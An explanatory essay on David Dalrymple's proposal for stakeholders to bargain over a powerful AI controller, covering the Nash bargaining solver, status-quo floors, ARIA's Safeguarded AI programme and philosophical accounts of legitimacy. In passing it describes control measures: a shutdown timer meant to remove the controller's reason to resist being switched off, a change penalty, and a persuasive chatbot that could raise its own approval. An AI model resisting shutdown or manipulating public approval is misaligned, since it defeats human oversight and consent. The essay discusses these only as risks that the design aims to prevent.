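# Who bargains over an AI controller: choosing stakeholders, representing them, and the legitimacy of the result

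## How stakeholders would bargain over an AI controller

Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, have proposed that people should bargain over what a very powerful AI system may do before anyone switches it on. This system, called a controller, is an AI policy (a rule for choosing what to do next based on what the system observes) that acts in the world once the stakeholders have settled its limits. The stakeholders, or parties, could be individuals, companies, governments or other groups. Each party states what it wants. An algorithm then calculates how well each party would fare under many candidate policies and picks one, and the parties decide whether to deploy it. No one has built such a controller. So far there is a design, some argument about it, and a small amount of funded research.

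The best developed version comes from David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes online as davidad and later directed the Safeguarded AI research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), he asked what kind of AI system could end the "acute risk period" (the years in which somebody might build an AI that nobody can control) without creating risks worse than the status quo. He wanted a stopgap that would hold off catastrophe while people worked on the harder problem of giving an AI the right values, not a system to which humanity could hand over its affairs for good.

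That modest aim explains the bargaining. Someone who wants an AI to pursue the good has to specify what the good is, a task AI researchers call outer alignment. Dalrymple's design instead lets the parties bring their own, conflicting specifications and searches for a policy they can all accept. Kolly and Segerie, who explained the plan in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), listed this "political bargain in place of outer alignment" among their criticisms. Dalrymple proofread their explanation.

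### From preferences to a deployed policy

The architecture separates jobs that a single large AI model might otherwise do together: describing the world, recording what people want, planning, and acting.

Representatives of the parties first set an agenda, using a recommendation system to agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation. AI services called modellers then draft a formal mathematical model of the relevant parts of the world, which human experts check piece by piece, much as programmers review each other's code. Other services, called elicitors, help each party express its wishes in the language of that model. Some elicitors test the parties' first drafts by searching for courses of events that satisfy everything a party has asked for but that the party would hate, so that it can fix its wording. Version-control software tracks the changes, who has reviewed what,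 and where the parties have agreed to disagree.

Most of the wishes would be prohibitions, and a few would describe the job to be done. Kolly and Segerie give two examples of prohibitions, that the controller should not raise people's probability of dying and that it should not hurt them physically. They expect the wishes to conflict most of the time, which is why the next steps are needed.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring its behaviour, now produces a range of candidate policies, each from a different weighting of the parties' specifications. One training run might give 90% of the weight to one party's wishes and 10% to another's, and the next might weight them equally. Software also has to prove bounds on each policy's behaviour across the whole formal model, including its worst cases. The candidates then go to the bargaining solver, an algorithm that computes each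 party's utility under each policy and selects one policy or a lottery over several. For the lottery, davidad suggested a tamper-proof public source of random numbers, such as drand, whose output anyone can verify afterwards.

After the solver proposes a policy, a review process gives the parties reports on the policy and on where the world is heading without it. The parties then decide whether to deploy by weighted majority vote, or by some other procedure that a weighted majority prefers. If they approve, the controller starts operating and delegates detailed tasks to narrower, short-lived AI systems.

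The controller also runs on a timer. During training, it is scored only on what happens up to a set date, so it should have no reason to resist being switched off then, and the parties can change course. How long the timer should run is unsettled. davidad thought the founding coalition might choose some number of decades for the top-level policy, whereas Kolly and Segerie, a few months later, gave a week as their example. The length matters a good deal to anyone who loses in the first round of bargaining, because they may have to wait that long to renegotiate.

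### The arithmetic of the bargain

Each candidate policy gives every party a utility, a number representing how good the party considers the outcome. The feasible set is all the combinations of utilities that the policies and lotteries over them can produce. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off, and an outcome is Pareto-optimal when no Pareto improvement on it is possible.

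Pareto-optimality alone gives each party very little protection. If two parties have 10 units of utility to share, an outcome that gives all 10 to one of them is Pareto-optimal, because the other can gain only if the first loses. The 2022 design requires only Pareto-optimality of the solver and leaves the comparison with the status quo to the reviewers, who vote. A status-quo floor is much stricter, because it excludes every policy that would leave any party worse off than in a stated baseline.

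Many outcomes may clear the floor, so the solver still needs a rule for choosing among them. The mathematician John Nash published the best known one in 1950. It starts from a disagreement point, the utilities from which one measures each party's gain, and selects the feasible outcome with the largest product of gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

Here u₁ is the first party's utility under the outcome, d₁ is its utility at the disagreement point, and so on for all n parties. No party's gain, uᵢ − dᵢ, may be negative. Raising each party's gain to a power, called its bargaining weight, lets some parties count for more than others. Equal weights select the same outcome as the unweighted product.

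Multiplying the parties' utilities has an advantage over adding them, which is that utilities have no common unit across parties. A party could dominate a sum by reporting all its utilities as numbers a hundred times larger. In a product, that rescaling multiplies every outcome's score by a hundred, so the ranking of outcomes stays the same.

Suppose the parties can divide the 10 units however they like, and the disagreement point is the status quo, which gives the first party 4 units and the second 1. That leaves a surplus of 10 − 5 = 5 units to bargain over. If the first party receives x, it gains x − 4, and the second gains (10 − x) − 1 = 9 − x. The product of their gains, (x − 4)(9 − x), is largest at x = 6.5, halfway between 4 and 9.

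| Division | Gains over 4 and 1 | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 1 and 4 | 4 |
| 6 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 6 |
| 6.5 and 3.5 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 8 and 2 | 4 and 1 | 4 |

The Nash solution therefore splits the surplus equally. The parties end with 6.5 and 3.5, which leaves their initial gap of 3 units unchanged.

A lottery can break the promise that nobody loses, even when every party gains on average. A fair coin toss between giving the parties 10 and 0 and giving them 3 and 7 is worth, on average, 6.5 to the first and 3.5 to the second, which is the Nash result. But one party is certain to end up below the status quo, because either the second gets 0 instead of 1 or the first gets 3 instead of 4. Kolly and Segerie describe the solver as working with expected utilities, and a floor on expected utility would allow this coin toss. Parties who want a guarantee about what they actually receive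 would have to impose the floor on every outcome of the lottery, which leaves the solver fewer options.

### Fair Pareto improvements and the random dictator

Dalrymple named a specific bargaining rule in his 2023 *A list of core AI safety problems*, which gives his hoped-for solution to each problem. The last item, number 13, is an ethical requirement that whoever proposes to end the acute risk period should propose something "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens". The proposal should meet this standard both by the citizens' own lights and from what he called a depersonalised well-being perspective, presumably an impartial estimate of how well their lives go. He also gave a practical reason, which is that engineers, governments and other stakeholders have to feel good about the project and be able to work together without hiding their goals.

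This promise was wider than the one in davidad's post of the year before, where he hoped that switching to his strategy would be a strong Pareto improvement for an "implementation-adequate coalition", meaning enough of the relevant decision-makers to carry out the plan. Such a coalition could be quite small. Item 13 extends the benefit to every citizen, but the solution beneath it still takes its models and specifications from "all stakeholders", and Dalrymple did not say how a citizen becomes one. He also gave no separate method for checking the impartial standard, and a solver that works only from what the parties submit can judge a policy only by those parties' standards.

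The proposal is to search for a Nash bargaining solution "with respect to the random dictator policy", in which one party is drawn by lot and chooses the outcome. Each party's expected utility under that policy becomes its disagreement point. The policy is fair in that every party has the same chance of being drawn. But a dictator ignores everyone else's interests, so a sensible compromise will often leave every party better off than the lottery would.

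A commenter objected that this baseline could be dangerous. A small group of fanatics, if drawn, might have the AI torture everyone they regard as heretics, and the threat alone would force other parties into terrible concessions. Dalrymple replied in the comments on *A list of core AI safety problems* that the dictator would not dictate everything. The dictator would only pick which Pareto improvement to carry out, and an improvement here means an improvement on a world with "no superintelligence". Torturing heretics leaves the heretics worse off than in that world, so it is not on the menu. (The critic answered that if some people count any benefit to a heretic as a loss to themselves, the menu may be empty.)

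The clarified rule uses two different baselines, and it is easy to run them together. Return to the parties whose status quo is 4 and 1, and treat that as the world without superintelligence. Suppose that training has produced just three policies:

- Policy A gives the first party 9 and the second 1.
- Policy B gives the first party 4 and the second 6.
- Policy C gives the first party 8 and the second 5.

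All three policies meet the floor. As dictator, the first party would choose A and the second would choose B, so an even draw is worth (9 + 4) / 2 = 6.5 to the first and (1 + 6) / 2 = 3.5 to the second. Those averages are the disagreement point. The solver selects policy C, which gives each party 1.5 more. The floor stays at 4 and 1 throughout. It limits which policies a dictator can choose, and those choices set the disagreement point from which the solver measures gains.

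Without policy C, the parties would have had nothing to bargain about. A and B each divide 10 units between the parties, and the draw between them is already worth 6.5 and 3.5, the same result as Nash bargaining from the status quo. If Dalrymple had let the dictator take all 10 units, the draw would have been worth 5 to each. The clarification therefore removes the torturers but also carries some of the inequality of the starting point into the disagreement point. Other baselines would carry over more or less of it.

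### What the floor allows a controller to attempt

A floor that guarantees every party at least what it has under the status quo also lets each party veto any policy that would leave it worse off. For example, suppose the second party has 1 unit under the status quo. A policy that gives the first party 29.5 units and the second 0.5 would fail, even though it produces six times the status quo total. The first party could make the policy acceptable by giving the second half a unit, if the controller has some means of making the transfer. In practice, a party's loss may be hard to compensate. Dalrymple's plan includes worldwide limits on the computing hardware that anyone may use for AI, with monitoring to enforce them. A government that relies on a lead in AI for its security would be worse off under these limits, so the controller's designers would have to find something the government values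 at least as much. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple accepts that states would have to negotiate and agree on the objectives internationally.

The floor therefore favours tasks from which nearly everyone gains and few have anything to lose. Dalrymple chooses tasks of this kind, such as preventing catastrophes and perhaps a few limited constructive jobs like supplying clean water. Other parts of the design restrict the tasks further. In an annex to Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple explains that he would define safety largely by boundaries that the controller must not cross, including the boundary of a human body. Such a controller could prevent deaths from violence or pandemics, but it probably could not ensure that nobody died of cancer, which occurs inside the body. Almost every party might welcome a cure, so it might easily meet the floor, but the separate boundary rule would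 still be an obstacle.

The design also uses the status quo to set a penalty, which has a different purpose from the floor. Point 5.1.4 of *A list of core AI safety problems* lowers a policy's score the further it moves the world from the course events would have taken if no powerful AI system had acted. Dalrymple worries that the easiest plan for reaching some limited goal may involve seizing control of a great many unrelated things. The penalty applies to any change, whether or not anyone minds. Providing clean water to a whole continent is a large change, so it would lower the score even though it harms no party. Moving a single shrine would barely lower the score, but the floor forbids it if one party holds the shrine sacred and receives nothing in return. A good enough result elsewhere can outweigh the penalty, while a breach of the floor disqualifies the policy outright.

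If change is penalized, the controller could improve its score by forcing events to follow their predicted course, for instance by making people do what the forecast had them doing. Dalrymple addresses this problem in point 5.1.5 by deliberately making the model unable to predict human decisions. If the controller cannot tell what people would have done, its surest way to stay close to that outcome is to leave them alone.

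Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of the ARIA programme, uses the status quo differently. His example of a safety specification limits the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed had the controller done nothing. This tests for physical injury, so a party could be uninjured and still consider itself worse off. The baseline also differs from a world with "no superintelligence". If one controller does nothing, other companies' AI systems carry on as before, whereas a world with no superintelligence excludes the most dangerous of these. The choice of baseline could change who gains. In the annex to Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple argues that decision-makers will find the bargain attractive if they believe that even the winner of a race to build advanced AI faces a real chance of catastrophe. Many policies are improvements on that race,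 but fewer are improvements on a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, because compared with that world any risk that the controller itself goes wrong counts as a loss.

### From the architecture to Safeguarded AI

In the comments on *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple described the architecture as closer to a research agenda than to an engineering plan, and put its chance of working in time at about 30%. The bargaining mechanism was one of the missing pieces. In Kolly and Segerie's roadmap, it is to be "fleshed out" before the leading AI companies commit to the plan, a commitment Dalrymple hoped for in late 2024 or 2025. According to a caveat in the annex, somebody must first decide who counts as a stakeholder with high bargaining power. Dalrymple mentioned citizens' assemblies and elected representatives as possibilities.

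Safeguarded AI, which ARIA backed with £59m, let Dalrymple pursue a smaller version of the plan. Its original goal was a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use mathematical proof to keep other AI systems within agreed limits in one area at a time, such as balancing an electricity grid. Dalrymple saw that a method for making AI obey any specification is risky if the people affected have had no say in the specification. He gave this problem to a strand of the programme called sociotechnical integration, or TA1.4. Its researchers were to develop ways for diverse groups to deliberate about acceptable risks, "suggest quantitative bargaining solutions", and make go/no-go decisions on each deployment. These tasks resemble the solver and the review of 2022. In March 2024 he added a note to the old post saying that the thesis had largely superseded it.

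ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals dated 15 October, offered £3.4m to between two and six teams for up to 18 months. One of its open problems was which bargaining solutions or voting mechanisms could best handle "irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances, and preferences". ARIA suggested that applicants could, for example, find ways to explore the range of Pareto-optimal policies and reach the bargained one without an impractical number of training rounds, an approach very close to the bargaining solver.

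ARIA chose six teams, which ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page for the strand lists as follows:

- Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI, on AI systems that follow the law.
- Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute, on better formal models of society.
- Alex Petropoulos of the Centre for Future Generations, on how organisations that develop advanced AI should govern themselves.
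- Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham, with Yang Zhang of the CISPA Helmholtz Center, on verifying AI safety while preserving privacy.
- Markus Brill of the University of Warwick, on combining people's safety preferences by the methods of social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and collective decisions.
- Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation, on specifications that come out of public deliberation.

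Judging by the titles, Brill's project is the one closest to the solver. What it has published so far leans towards voting. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, a paper from September with Brill among its authors, ask which options a society should consent to when each voter reports both a utility for every option and a list of those she finds acceptable. Their rules return a set of permitted options, which may be empty, and leave the final choice to somebody else. In one of them a group's blocking power grows with its size, so that a tenth of the voters, if they agree, can exclude roughly the tenth of the options they like least. A single party among thousands could block next to nothing, where a status-quo floor would give it a veto. In November came *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026),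 which treats two methods of training AI on human preferences as voting rules. Brill's project supported two of its authors, Holliday and Maura-Rivero. (The N in NLHF does stand for Nash, but it refers to his theory of equilibrium in games and has no connection with the bargaining solution.)

By then the programme around these teams had changed direction. The change began on 28 November 2025 with ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview in which Dalrymple explained why he had stopped the competition for the programme's machine-learning work shortly before applications closed. Commercial AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the capabilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway. ARIA would instead focus on general tools for mathematical proof and verification, and his leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified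 firewall. In the following months ARIA dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems such as power grids and chose cybersecurity as the first use of the tools. Dalrymple became an adviser to the programme, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the beginning, took over as director.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann confirmed that the £18m once meant for machine learning had gone to the tools. She also gave a political reason for the change: international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, at least in good time. The new programme aims to make society more resilient and does not depend on the bargain between states that the original plan needed.

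The sociotechnical strand survived the turn, at least on paper. ARIA said it would keep existing contracts, funding and objectives in the tooling area, which includes the strand. Ammann still lists "quantitative bargaining solutions" among the strand's concerns and now asks for methods that work when the parties' preferences are only partly known. But there is little sign of new money. She describes the tooling area as fully funded, and by June 2026 ARIA had moved the sociotechnical call to the archive on its *Safeguarded AI* page for funded projects. ARIA notified the winning teams in February 2025, so projects that ran for the full 18 months would have finished around the autumn of 2026. A second phase, with £1m to evaluate the effects of Safeguarded AI systems on society, was due to open for applications in late 2026. In November ARIA did not mention it on its *Safeguarded AI* page and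 gave most prominence to eight new cybersecurity projects, worth £22m. The whole programme ends in late 2027.

Nobody has built the controller. Looking back at the plan after about two years, a co-author of *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* praised Dalrymple's success in building coalitions but regretted that there was still no prototype, even in a world as simple as a video game.

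## What legitimacy means and how a bargain might supply it

Even if someone builds a bargained controller and it works as planned, a person who had no part in the bargain could ask what gives it the right to limit the computers she may use. Her question is about legitimacy, which political philosophers usually define as a right to rule. For a controller, legitimacy means the moral standing to make decisions that bind people.

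Simmons and Buchanan disagree about how much that standing includes. Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, defined a state's legitimacy as a complex right to be the only body that imposes binding duties on its subjects, to have them comply, and to use force if they do not. Buchanan (2002), in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy*, gave a less demanding definition, on which a body is legitimate if it is morally justified in wielding political power. By wielding political power he means trying to hold a monopoly on making, applying and enforcing the law in some territory. He treats whether anyone has a duty to obey such a body as a separate question, and finds it problematic to say that people owe anything to an institutional structure rather than to the people who hold office in it.

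Buchanan's weaker notion suits a controller better. Software that can block a dangerous training run does not depend on anyone's obedience, and it would be odd to say people owed it any. If they owe compliance at all, they probably owe it to one another. A controller that only supplied clean water would hardly wield political power, but one that enforced worldwide limits on computing hardware would come close, because it would impose rules on everyone and stop anyone who tried to set up a rival.

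### Benefits, justice, order and approval

A policy can benefit every party without being legitimate. The two are easy to confuse here because a status-quo floor ensures that no party ends up worse off. In the earlier example, policy C raised two parties from 4 units and 1 unit to 8 and 5. Suppose an engineer with access to the solver deploys policy C without asking either of them. Both are 4 units better off, as they would have been if they had approved the policy, but the engineer had no right to impose it. Simmons makes the same point about states and businesses. A business may be efficient, generous and useful to its willing customers without having any right to make you a customer, and giving people benefits they didn't ask for does not create a right to give them orders.

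In a footnote Simmons goes further and denies that being preferable to the current situation is enough even to justify an institution. He was thinking of Thomas Hobbes, who seems to have believed that any state is better than none. The floor guarantees more than Hobbes did, since it protects each party separately and not just people on the whole. But it is still measured against the current situation, which may be a poor standard.

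On most views, legitimacy also differs from justice. A parliament can pass an unjust tax by a fair vote. John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate without being just, but not just without being legitimate. Philip Pettit thinks they can also be just without being legitimate, according to Fabienne Peter's survey *Political Legitimacy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010, revised 2023). On his view, an invader who imposed a just constitution by force would presumably have created a just but illegitimate state. Valentini, in *Assessing the Global Order*, rejects the contrast and argues that liberal justice and legitimacy are one value, equal respect for persons, applied to different circumstances. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, give a practical reason for keeping the two apart. People disagree deeply about justice, so if they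 supported only institutions they considered fully just, they would rarely support the same one.

An occupying army may keep excellent order in a city it has no right to govern. If enough people also go along with its claim to rule, philosophers call it a de facto authority. A controller that nobody could evade would be extremely effective, but its effectiveness would not be evidence of its legitimacy.

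The residents of the occupied city might even come to believe that the army is entitled to rule them. Many social scientists, following Max Weber, call this kind of acceptance legitimacy, and surveys can measure it. Simmons objects that, on this definition, a state could make itself legitimate by indoctrination or mind control. A controller might be able to do the same. When Kolly and Segerie describe how stakeholders would choose the controller's main task, one of their two examples is "a very persuasive chatbot", which could presumably raise its own approval in such surveys.

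### Where the right to rule might come from

John Locke, writing in the seventeenth century, thought legitimacy came from actual consent, so nobody can be subject to another's political power without having agreed to it. Simmons defends a version of this view. Since consent is a relationship between a state and a particular person, a state can be legitimate towards one of its residents and illegitimate towards her neighbour. The consent has to be free and informed, and it cannot bind anyone to an immoral arrangement. Locke also thought that no rational creature would change its condition intending to be worse off, and Simmons reads him as concluding that consent binds people only to a state at least as good for them as having no state. On this reading, that floor is one of the conditions for a valid agreement, and meeting it doesn't show that anyone has agreed.

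David Hume objected to Locke that hardly any state began by consent. A controller could do better, because its designers can ask people before they switch it on. But asking is not enough if refusing would be ruinous. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that a weak democracy joins the World Trade Organization voluntarily in any substantial sense, given what it would lose by staying out. A small country deciding whether to join a coalition that had the world's most powerful AI system would have even less of a choice.

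On Simmons's account, a state may resist active efforts to undermine it, but someone who merely declines to take part is not attacking anyone. People also have a duty not to harm others, whether or not they belong to a state. A follower of Locke could therefore let the controller stop a person who is about to release a lethal AI, even if that person had refused to take part. A worldwide limit on hardware would be much harder for him to justify, because it would also ration the chips of people who would have done no harm with them.

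Democratic accounts require much less agreement. A decision can bind those who voted against it if everyone had a fair and equal part in making it. Buchanan concludes that where democratic authorization is possible, only a democratic government is legitimate. But David Estlund points out that fairness alone does not justify democracy, since flipping a coin is fair too. His point also applies to Dalrymple's random dictator, which is fair but gives the parties equal chances instead of an equal say. Thomas Christiano answers that only democracy publicly treats people as equals, which would be hard to claim for a lottery over dictators.

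For a worldwide controller, democratic authorization may not be possible. Buchanan and Keohane see no global public and no global political structure through which everyone could have an equal say. They instead propose a looser test for international bodies. They presume that such a body is illegitimate without the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights. It should also avoid serious injustice, provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, do what it professes to do, and let outsiders challenge the terms of its accountability. davidad's timer would help with the last requirement by eventually forcing the parties to reopen the terms, but a timer of several decades would not help much.

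A third tradition goes back to Immanuel Kant, who required that each law be one to which everyone could have consented. In Rawls's version, political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens can endorse as reasonable and rational people. Neither version requires anyone to have actually agreed. Simmons thinks this answers a different question, because it shows at most that a state is a good kind of state to have, not that it has any special claim on you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a possible reply, that the main task of a theory of legitimacy is to say when coercion is justified, and for that purpose people need a justification.

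Finally, some accounts base legitimacy on results. Jeremy Bentham judged laws by whether they made citizens happier. Joseph Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if people better follow the reasons they already have by treating its directives as binding than by working things out for themselves. Christopher Wellman argues that a state may coerce you because of what this does for others, much as you may have to help a stranger in danger. His argument would suit a controller that did prevent a catastrophe. In her survey, Peter asks whether undemocratic decisions can be legitimate when the threat to life is enormous, the evidence about what to do is robust, and the democratic process is failing. Advocates of a controller could plausibly claim that the threat is enormous, but they would have difficulty showing that the evidence is robust while experts still disagree about how likely an AI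 catastrophe is and what would stop it. In a 2023 book, Peter holds that legitimacy depends on more than respect for the citizens' will, but that appeals to superior knowledge often fail because the evidence usually leaves political decisions open.

If results are what matter, a policy should be compared with the available alternatives rather than with the status quo. A policy that gave the two parties 4.1 and 1.1 units would improve on a status quo of 4 and 1, but it would be far worse for both than policy C, which gives them 8 and 5. Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution's legitimacy is in question when a much better, morally acceptable alternative is available and switching to it would not be excessively burdensome.

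### What the proponents claim

Dalrymple has claimed little about legitimacy, and most of it concerns acceptance. In his annex to Kolly and Segerie, he says that decision-makers would find it "more palatable or acceptable" to join a coalition if there were a convincing account of how its AI would be run, with everybody better off than under the status quo. He adds that the architecture offers a "narrative" about regulating AI or computing power in which "fairness" or the public benefit counts as well as safety. He cautions that somebody must also say something substantive about who gets high bargaining power. This is a large caveat, because a bargain among the wrong people could be just as palatable to those inside it.

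*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) gives a respectable argument for starting with what the parties find attractive. If they would rather build separate machines and compete, the question of whose values a jointly owned AI "ought" to serve is moot, because the joint system will never exist. This is hard to deny, but it only covers parties who have an alternative. A fishing village that could never build its own machine can neither compete nor hold up the project, so the argument gives the founders no reason to invite it.

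In 2024, ARIA set a more demanding aim for its sociotechnical strand, which was to have the development and deployment of Safeguarded AI governed in "legitimate ways, through public, representative input". Its call treats bargaining solutions and legitimate governance as separate open problems, and it names representation, accountability and explanation as possible sources of legitimacy. ARIA evidently did not expect a good bargaining rule to make governance legitimate without them.

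### The argument in six premises

None of these proponents has set out a complete argument from the bargain to the right to rule. Kolly and Segerie supply most of the materials for one in their criticism of the plan. They ask who the stakeholders would be (countries, religions, companies, people from the future?), how they would be represented and weighted, and how anyone would evaluate their gains and losses. A defender has to answer those questions and add that the parties actually agree. The strongest argument would then run:

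1. Everyone with a claim to a say is a party to the bargain.
2. The bargain counts and weights the parties properly.
3. Each party's representatives really speak for it.
4. People who cannot take part, such as future generations, have adequate protection.
5. The status-quo floor is a fair starting point.
6. The parties reach an agreement and ratify it properly.

Therefore the controller is legitimate.

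Few people would need all six, because the accounts of legitimacy rely on different ones.

| Premise | Actual consent | Democratic procedure | Justification to each person | Good results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Parties | Yes, everyone it binds | Yes | Everyone needs a justification, but not a seat | Only as a source of information |
| 2. Weights | No, if all freely agree | Yes | Yes | Yes, in weighing interests |
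| 3. Representatives | Yes, with each person's authority | Yes | No | Only as a source of information |
| 4. Absent people | Yes, but their consent is unavailable | Yes, though a vote cannot include them | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Floor | Only as a minimum | No | Yes, if the bargain starts from it | No |
| 6. Agreement | Yes, from each person | Yes, but a majority may be enough | No | No |

Weights do not matter much to a consent theorist, because a party that freely and knowingly settles for a tiny share of the surplus has still agreed to it. A democrat cares a great deal about weights and would want to know why one party's wishes counted ten times as much as another's. But a democrat does not need the floor and might well oppose it, because elected governments routinely leave some people worse off than before, for example by taxing them, and a floor would let each of those people block the majority.

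Premise 4 is awkward for the consent account because people who are not yet born cannot consent. The controller could be legitimate towards the adults who signed, but it would need each later generation's consent as that generation grew up. On the results account, a controller could be illegitimate even if all six premises were true of it, because a far better policy had been available. It could also be legitimate if all six were false, provided it worked very well.

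The argument's breadth therefore helps its defender, who can lose a premise and still have some account of legitimacy to fall back on. But it also makes it tempting to change the subject. A defender might first say that the parties agreed, then, when questioned, that they would have agreed, and finally that the policy is good for them anyway. These are three theories of legitimacy, and each has different requirements.

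### When a compromise becomes an agreement

When the solver returns a policy, the parties have not yet agreed to anything. Each has stated its preferences, but that doesn't commit it to accepting the result. Similarly, a mediator may listen to a divorcing couple and draft a fair settlement, but it binds neither of them until they sign it.

A defender might answer that rational parties would have agreed to the Nash solution. This is an appeal to hypothetical consent, which philosophers take seriously as a form of justification; *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (2000) is devoted to contract theories of that kind. The appeal can help a defender who relies on Kant or Rawls, but for Simmons hypothetical consent cannot replace actual consent. The claim also depends on the solver having the right utilities and disagreement point, and the parties may dispute both.

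The parties could close the gap by agreeing in advance to be bound by the solver's choice, as companies do when they agree to arbitration. Buchanan and Keohane explain that if I have agreed to follow my club's rules, I have a reason to follow a particular rule even if I think it is silly. Such an agreement would be genuine consent, but consent binds only if it is informed. The parties would be agreeing rashly unless they could foresee the range of policies the solver might select.

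davidad did not ask for this commitment in 2022. The reports in his review stage would make the parties' eventual decision better informed, which the consent account requires. But a weighted majority can carry that decision, so some parties may find themselves under a policy that they voted against. They have agreed to it only if they had earlier agreed to be bound by the vote.

### Bargaining for advantage and giving reasons

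A bargainer accepts a deal if it is better for her than no deal. Views descended from Kant and Rawls, often called contractualist, instead require the terms to rest on reasons that each person could accept. The two standards often recommend the same policy, but they recommend different ones when one party is stronger.

In the 10-unit example, the status quo gives the parties 4 and 1, and Nash bargaining from that point gives them 6.5 and 3.5. If the first party learns to build its own machine and can expect 6 units should the talks fail, the disagreement point becomes 6 and 1. The surplus is then only 3 units, and splitting it equally gives 7.5 and 2.5. If the first party's machine would also take away the second party's one remaining unit, the disagreement point becomes 6 and 0, the surplus is 4, and the parties end with 8 and 2.

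The second party has lost 1.5 units compared with the original division, though nobody's needs have changed and the total to share is the same. It still has more than the 1 unit it began with, so the result is above the floor. As a bargainer it should accept, because 2 units are better than nothing. A contractualist would ask the first party to justify its extra 1.5 units. If the first party built the machine by its own honest efforts, it can reasonably ask why it should join a scheme that leaves it worse off than working alone, and that might justify part of the gain. But the last half unit comes entirely from its ability to hurt the second party, and it is hard to think of a justification for that half unit that the second party could accept.

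The contrast is less sharp on one recent version of the contractualist view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerald Gaus and others hold that reasonable people need only converge on a decision, each for their own reasons. A bargain looks similar, since the solver's result doesn't depend on why a party likes a policy. But Gaus is concerned with what reasonable people could support, while the solver works from the preferences and alternatives the parties actually have. Versions that require shared reasons are more restrictive, and critics complain that they leave very little for a government to do legitimately. That is less of a problem for a controller with few tasks. Nearly everyone could accept the reasons for preventing a pandemic, for example, whatever their religion or politics.

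Dalrymple's random-dictator rule is somewhat closer to the contractualist position. Its disagreement point comes from a fair draw among improvements on a world without superintelligence, so the solver still returns 6.5 and 3.5 despite the first party's new machine. But the machine does affect whether the first party takes part. That party gains half a unit by joining if it expects 6 units alone, but does better by staying out if it expects 7. In the second case, the others must either offer it more than the rule allows or go ahead without it.

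## Which parties have a claim to a place, and who decides

The argument begins with the premise that everyone with a claim to a say is a party to the bargain. Dalrymple has given two answers to the question of who these people are but worked out neither in detail.

In 2022, davidad had in mind an "implementation-adequate coalition", whose members have a claim to a place because the plan would fail without them. A year later, in *A list of core AI safety problems*, he aimed to benefit citizens, who also have a claim, since the controller will change their lives.

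### The coalition and the citizens

The roadmap in Kolly and Segerie suggests who would be in the coalition. It starts with the leading AI companies, because getting them to invest in the architecture together is "the critical thing", and follows with an international consortium by 2029. In the annex, Dalrymple compares the structure to the Apollo programme or the International Space Station. He expected his design to need techniques that different AI companies are good at, so he thought it natural for many companies and countries to take part.

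The two lists differ a good deal. An AI company would be among the first members of the coalition although it isn't a citizen of any state, while the plan could go ahead without a farmer in Malawi, who is a citizen. Dalrymple presumably meant everybody, but "citizens" is an odd word for a worldwide plan because it leaves out stateless refugees, who would be as exposed to a badly designed controller as anyone else.

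They would also justify different things. If the coalition is large enough and every member gains, the plan can happen and the members have a reason to stay in it, but this gives them no authority over anyone else. Oil producers could form a coalition big enough to set the world price, and all gain from it, without acquiring a right to set the price. Under the list of citizens, outsiders' interests count, but outsiders are promised benefits without a place in the negotiations. For example, in the comments under his 2022 post, davidad hoped for a specification that would guarantee a "baseline minimum of good things", such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living.

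Kolly and Segerie's list of possible parties also includes ethnicities and generations, and many of the parties overlap. A Catholic engineer in Brazil might have her country, church and employer all bargaining on her behalf, while her unemployed, non-religious neighbour would have only the country. Kolly and Segerie hoped that most stakeholders would put humanity's survival first. If so, the choice of parties may not matter much for preventing catastrophes, but it would still affect how strict the limits on hardware are, or whose water the controller cleans first.

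### Four grounds for a place

Philosophers who ask who should take part in a decision usually start with the people it affects. The all-affected principle, as Valentini defines it in *Who Should Decide?*, gives a say to all and only those people. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, attribute much of its appeal to its simplicity. The principle explains why it was wrong for parliaments to make laws about women without giving women a vote, and why a country should not build a nuclear power station on its border without involving its neighbours.

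Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, doubts that having an interest at stake is enough to give someone a claim to take part in a decision. Candidates for a job have a great deal at stake in the appointment, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. They can demand only that the committee consider them fairly. Miller thinks that in collective decisions, too, people can usually insist only that those who decide give their interests due weight, and that they can insist on taking part in a smaller range of cases.

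A narrower test is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to people who must obey a rule, or who face force if they don't. Miller finds this more plausible, because people who live under enforceable rules risk domination by whoever makes the rules, and a vote offers some protection. But the test can be too narrow. Miller would expect a say in his residents' association's plans to plant trees and repaint buildings, although the association cannot compel him to do anything. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that even the best version of the principle has serious difficulties, and suggest treating it as part of the all-affected principle.

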